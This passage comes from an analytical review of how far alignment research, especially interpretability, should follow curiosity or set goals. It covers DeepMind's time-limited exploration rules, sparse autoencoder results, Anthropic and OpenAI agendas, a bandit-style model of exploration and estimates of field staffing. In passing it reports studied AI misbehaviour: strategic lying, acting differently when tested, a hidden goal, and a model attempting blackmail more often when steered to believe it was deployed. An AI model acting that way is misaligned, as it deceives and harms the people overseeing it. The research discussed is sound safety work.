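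This is a problem for Nesov's favourite examples, which are slow theoretical subjects. People most need help with these, but they are also least able to tell whether AI has finished the research, unless the theory leads to proofs or experiments. Researchers can make that easier to judge by leaving behind a precise question, the reason it matters for alignment, and a way to recognise a wrong answer. Deconfusion research can produce all three even if it never reaches a solution. If researchers leave only interesting observations, an AI can still work on them, but its overseers will have to decide for themselves what counts as finishing.

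## How much alignment research should be left to curiosity

People mostly disagree about how much time and money curiosity-driven alignment research should get, and what researchers should have to show for it. Hardly anyone wants alignment research to be entirely directed or entirely undirected. The debate is most concrete in interpretability, because in December 2025 a Google DeepMind team published rules for how long researchers should follow their curiosity and how they should check the results.

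### Curiosity with a time limit

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to pick a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when people test them. It also asks them to pick a proxy task for this goal. The task is good if success would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. But even a good task can mislead them. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss every strategic lie.

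Some projects start from the goal and the task. Others start from curiosity, and for these the team recommends a different procedure:

1. Start in a setting that looks useful from several points of view, such as real cases of deception by models in public use.
2. Set a period in advance and explore freely until it ends, stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is. The team aims for two weeks.
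3. Then look for a task that confirms the finding. A correct prediction about what some change to the model will do can be enough.
4. If no such task turns up, drop the project, or extend it once with a new time limit.

Researchers can choose the task after making the discovery, so they don't have to foresee what they will find. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, for example, compared models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary models they were built from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. After noticing this pattern, the researchers guessed that the ordinary model could also go back over its work but didn't do so at the right times. They then thought of a test, and built a hybrid in which the reasoning model did little except signal when the ordinary model should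 go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

These rules are much less demanding than requiring a theory of change for every project. They also fit the evidence from medical grants, where choosing the right field seemed to matter a lot and naming a disease in each project made little difference. But a successful prediction shows only that a discovery is real. The team relies on the choice of setting to make the discovery likely to help with safety too, and admits its idea of a useful setting is fuzzy.

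### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

The team's main evidence is its own experience in 2024, when it spent much of the year on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into readable pieces, called features, then uses them to approximate the original activity. Using fewer features makes the breakdown easier to read but the approximation less accurate.

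The researchers measured progress by this trade-off and found designs that improved it, but they couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would allow anyone to do. In the six months after the paper that made the method popular, they learned little about whether it could make a model's activity readable in general. They learned far more when they and others tried to use it for something.

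| Use | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifying text unlike the training examples | Mostly no more reliable than ordinary methods |
| Removing particular knowledge from a model | Poor |
| Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested | No better than a simple method based on one pair of prompts |
| Finding things that nobody was looking for | Useful |

The last row includes features that indicate whether a model knows about a particular person or thing. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found these by accident while studying why models make things up. By strengthening or weakening the features, they could make a model invent facts instead of admitting ignorance, or refuse to answer easy questions. Sparse autoencoders also helped researchers find a goal that others had hidden in a model.

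The team concluded that the method was useful, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it. They probably could not have reached that view by measuring reconstruction error alone.

This is a weaker case against curiosity than it first appears. The team's theory of change in 2024 was that a readable account of a model's activity would make many other things in interpretability easier. The team lacked a test that could show early on that this wasn't working. The episode therefore supports testing results, but it also shows that directed researchers with a plausible theory of change can lose most of a year. Sparse autoencoders also remain most useful for open-ended exploration.

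The team grants that undirected exploration may produce the most important insights, and that strict time limits may sacrifice some of them. Its members disagree about how much weight this deserves, but they agree that some fraction of the field should ideally work this way. Many researchers find such work the most appealing, so the team expects it to be over-represented relative to its value and wants less of it at the margin.

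### Other ways to mix curiosity and tests

Jack Lindsey, who leads a five-person team at Anthropic, leaves more to curiosity. The team takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that, and is wary of focusing on them.

One of the team's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found that the main direction in which the model's activity varied seemed to correspond to this character. They needed that finding before they could ask something testable, such as whether holding the activity at the Assistant end of that direction would make the model harder to manipulate. Under DeepMind's usual limit of two weeks and one extension,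 they might have stopped before they found it.

Both teams can cite the work on evaluation awareness in support of their view. DeepMind's researchers use it as an example of a focused project, with a goal and a proxy task. According to Lindsey, it started when someone wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model then attempted blackmail more often. More frequent blackmail would have been a terrible target to optimise for, because the researchers wanted to measure the behaviour accurately.

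DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group can safely relax the rules because it sees new models before almost anyone else, has access to private training data and has unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Most researchers don't have these advantages. The point about access seems right, because a curious person is likely to find something quickly in a setting nobody has examined. It also means that a funder can't learn much from the group's record about how well curiosity would work elsewhere.

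*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the older goal of understanding neural networks completely. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares partial methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works again. Nobody can tell when such a fix will stop working, because nobody knows why it works. Understanding why an alignment method works gives researchers a better chance of knowing whether it will still work on a very different model.

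Gao considers open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs" but also wants measurable progress. One way to measure it is to replace part of a model's activity with what a written explanation predicts and see whether the model performs worse. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, so researchers have to use easier ones for now.

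Researchers have made progress on the easier tests. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit used over 1,500. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this in models they had specially trained to be simple and have yet to show it in existing ones.

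A commenter doubted that anyone can fully understand an AI system, because these systems absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold. Answering one question with certainty would also require checking that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter added that if ambitious researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable, it isn't clear how they differ from pragmatic ones. The commenter still wanted the field to support most of the ambitious work, because it may last longer as models change.

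Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, would leave much of the work of understanding models to AI. Researchers would train an assistant on a task it can do well only by learning about a model's internals, such as predicting the effects of interventions. In Steinhardt's main example, one part of the assistant compresses the model's activity into a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions about the model's behaviour from this list alone. People can read the list and check many of the answers against what the model does.

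This approach has a built-in test and should improve with more computing power. But an assistant that predicts a model well may understand things that its users don't. That may be enough to catch a deceptive model, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what deception in a model consists of.

### Whether tests of usefulness crowd out understanding

Another critic of DeepMind's approach thinks it combines two kinds of score that researchers should keep apart. One measures whether researchers learned something about how a model works, and the other whether they improved a practical result. Studying a model's insides is slow and expensive. If researchers who do it have to compete with people who just rewrite the prompt, the projects that survive will be those that get better results than rewriting the prompt, which may not be the projects that taught people the most.

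DeepMind's team offers the partial answer that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues to find it. The team also accepts explanations that correctly predict an intervention's effect, even if the prediction has no obvious connection to safety, as long as understanding the phenomenon matters for the larger goal.

The worry about competition remains, because funders and company managers find a practical improvement easier to judge than an explanation. For example, in one recent technique, a language model describes another model's internal activity in words. Its developers warn that they can't tell which part of the activity led to a given description, and that descriptions could include things that aren't there. A description might help someone spot a dangerous model and still be wrong about why the model is dangerous.

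Results since December 2025 give some support to each side. In January 2026 researchers published AlgZoo, a collection of still uninterpreted neural networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Today's language models have many billions, so understanding them completely is probably a long way off. However, few people may have tried to explain the AlgZoo networks. On the other hand, better scores on existing tasks wouldn't have settled the disagreement at Anthropic about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

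AI systems have also become very good at alignment problems with a clear score, as the experiments with automated researchers showed. This makes a good proxy task more valuable, because AI can do much of the work of improving the score, and it makes people who work on proxy tasks easier to replace. Human researchers may then do more good by exploring and designing tasks than by working on existing ones.

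### How long to explore before a deadline

Statisticians call the choice between exploring and sticking with what works a "bandit problem", after slot machines. A gambler repeatedly chooses among machines with unknown payouts. Trying an unfamiliar machine has a cost now, but what the gambler learns may improve every later choice. In the last round there are no later choices, so the gambler should pick the machine that looks best. Exploration therefore loses value as the end approaches, but it is rarely worthless at the start.

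Suppose a researcher can work in an established direction that yields one unit of progress every two weeks, or try a new one that has a 1 in 5 chance of being productive. If the new direction is productive, half of the two-week periods yield six units and the rest yield nothing, for an average of three. If it isn't, it never yields anything. The new direction is therefore worth only 0.6 units every two weeks on average, so a researcher with two weeks left should stay with the established one.

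With six fortnights left, the established direction would yield 6 units. If the researcher spends the first fortnight on the new direction, there is a 1 in 10 chance of success. That would bring 6 units immediately and about 15 more in the other five fortnights. Otherwise the researcher goes back and makes 5 units. The average is

0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.6

Exploring is the better choice, although nine times out of ten it leads to nothing.

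Each fortnight without a success lowers the chance that the new direction is rich, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 9 after the first and 1 in 17 after the second. With *N* fortnights left, another attempt is worthwhile only if this chance is above 1/(*N* + 2). The table shows how long the researcher should continue without success. In the last column, a rich direction succeeds in only one fortnight in 20 but yields 60 units when it does, so its average yield is the same.

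| Time left | Longest exploration if rich directions show results quickly | Longest exploration if they show results slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | None | None |
| 12 weeks | 2 weeks | None |
| 1 year | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5 years | 10 weeks | 46 weeks |
| 30 years | 16 weeks | 114 weeks |

When results come quickly, someone with thirty years left should give up on a failing direction almost as soon as someone with five. This supports the DeepMind team's view that frequent checks would be worthwhile even if advanced AI were twenty years away. But when results come slowly, a two-week limit would miss nearly all of them, and a researcher with five years left should be willing to spend most of a year without success. The team accepts this for some subjects, such as designing new kinds of model, where a single attempt takes longer.

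The limits change little if successes are rare but very large. If rich directions were ten times rarer and ten times more productive, but still showed results quickly, the limit with five years left would be 12 weeks instead of 10. So the possibility of a great breakthrough is mainly a reason to try more directions. It justifies persisting much longer with each one only if great breakthroughs also take much longer to show any sign of working, as Darwin's did.

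A field should also keep exploring closer to the deadline than a lone researcher should. With four weeks left, a lone researcher gains nothing from trying the new direction. But if 100 researchers are working in the established direction, and all of them could switch if the new one proved more productive, having one of them explore for the first two weeks raises the group's expected progress from 200 units to almost 220. Only one person has to take the risk, so this supports having a few explorers rather than many, unless there are many directions to try.

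This assumes that the established direction yields progress. If directed researchers may be working on the wrong subproblem, the unit of progress they reliably make each fortnight is worth less, which makes exploration more valuable.

### Whether the field already has too much of it

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has the best public figures on how researchers are divided among agendas, with rough staff numbers for most of those it covers.

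| Kind of work | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Training models to behave as their developers want | More than 500 |
| Testing what models can do | 100 or more |
| Attacking models to find their faults | 100 or more |
| Filters, monitors and other safeguards | 100 or more |
| Reverse-engineering models | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
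| Eight theoretical agendas, added together | 14–73 |

The same person can appear under several agendas, so the totals count some people twice. Arb Research also used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry.

Within interpretability, about as many people work on practical uses of model internals (130 to 350) as on reverse engineering and sparse autoencoders (150 to 300). The practical total combines pragmatic interpretability with other uses that the review lists separately, including monitoring for dangerous concepts, steering models, detecting lies and extracting what a model knows but doesn't reveal. If only pragmatic interpretability is counted as practical, the figures seem to support the DeepMind team, because reverse engineering and sparse autoencoders together have about five times as many people.

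Across alignment as a whole, the claim looks doubtful. Most people work on training, testing, attacking or safeguarding current models, and idle curiosity doesn't obviously drive that work. However, the largest group is mainly company teams that train commercial models, and not everyone would call them alignment researchers. Another count, limited to organisations working on technical AI safety, found about 620 full-time staff in 2025. Reverse engineering and sparse autoencoders would make up between a quarter and a half of a field that size.

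Funding is even harder to track. Arb Research doesn't total it, though it describes the funders of sparse autoencoders and similar work as "everyone, roughly". Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spread its 2025 call for proposals over 21 research areas. That call and the UK AI Security Institute's fund both favour work with a stated purpose, but that purpose may not be the researcher's real reason for doing it.

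We can't tell from the figures whether curiosity-driven work is over-represented, mainly because they classify research by topic and not by the researcher's reasons. A company's purpose isn't a reliable guide to those reasons either. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

The DeepMind team's claim also concerns how many people do the work relative to its value. Three hundred people might be far too few if alignment requires complete understanding, but 30 might be too many if complete understanding is impossible. The team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. Its argument about what researchers enjoy gives some reason to suspect an excess, but salaries, company priorities and funders' requirements all counteract that tendency.

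Testing the claim would require asking researchers why they chose their projects, preferably before the results were in, and then comparing what the projects led to. A large funder could do this fairly cheaply. It could also set aside some grants for applicants who give no theory of change but agree to work in a promising area and have their findings tested later. If it chose among the qualified applicants by lottery, it could then compare winners with losers, although with only a few dozen grants it could easily miss the rare success that matters most.
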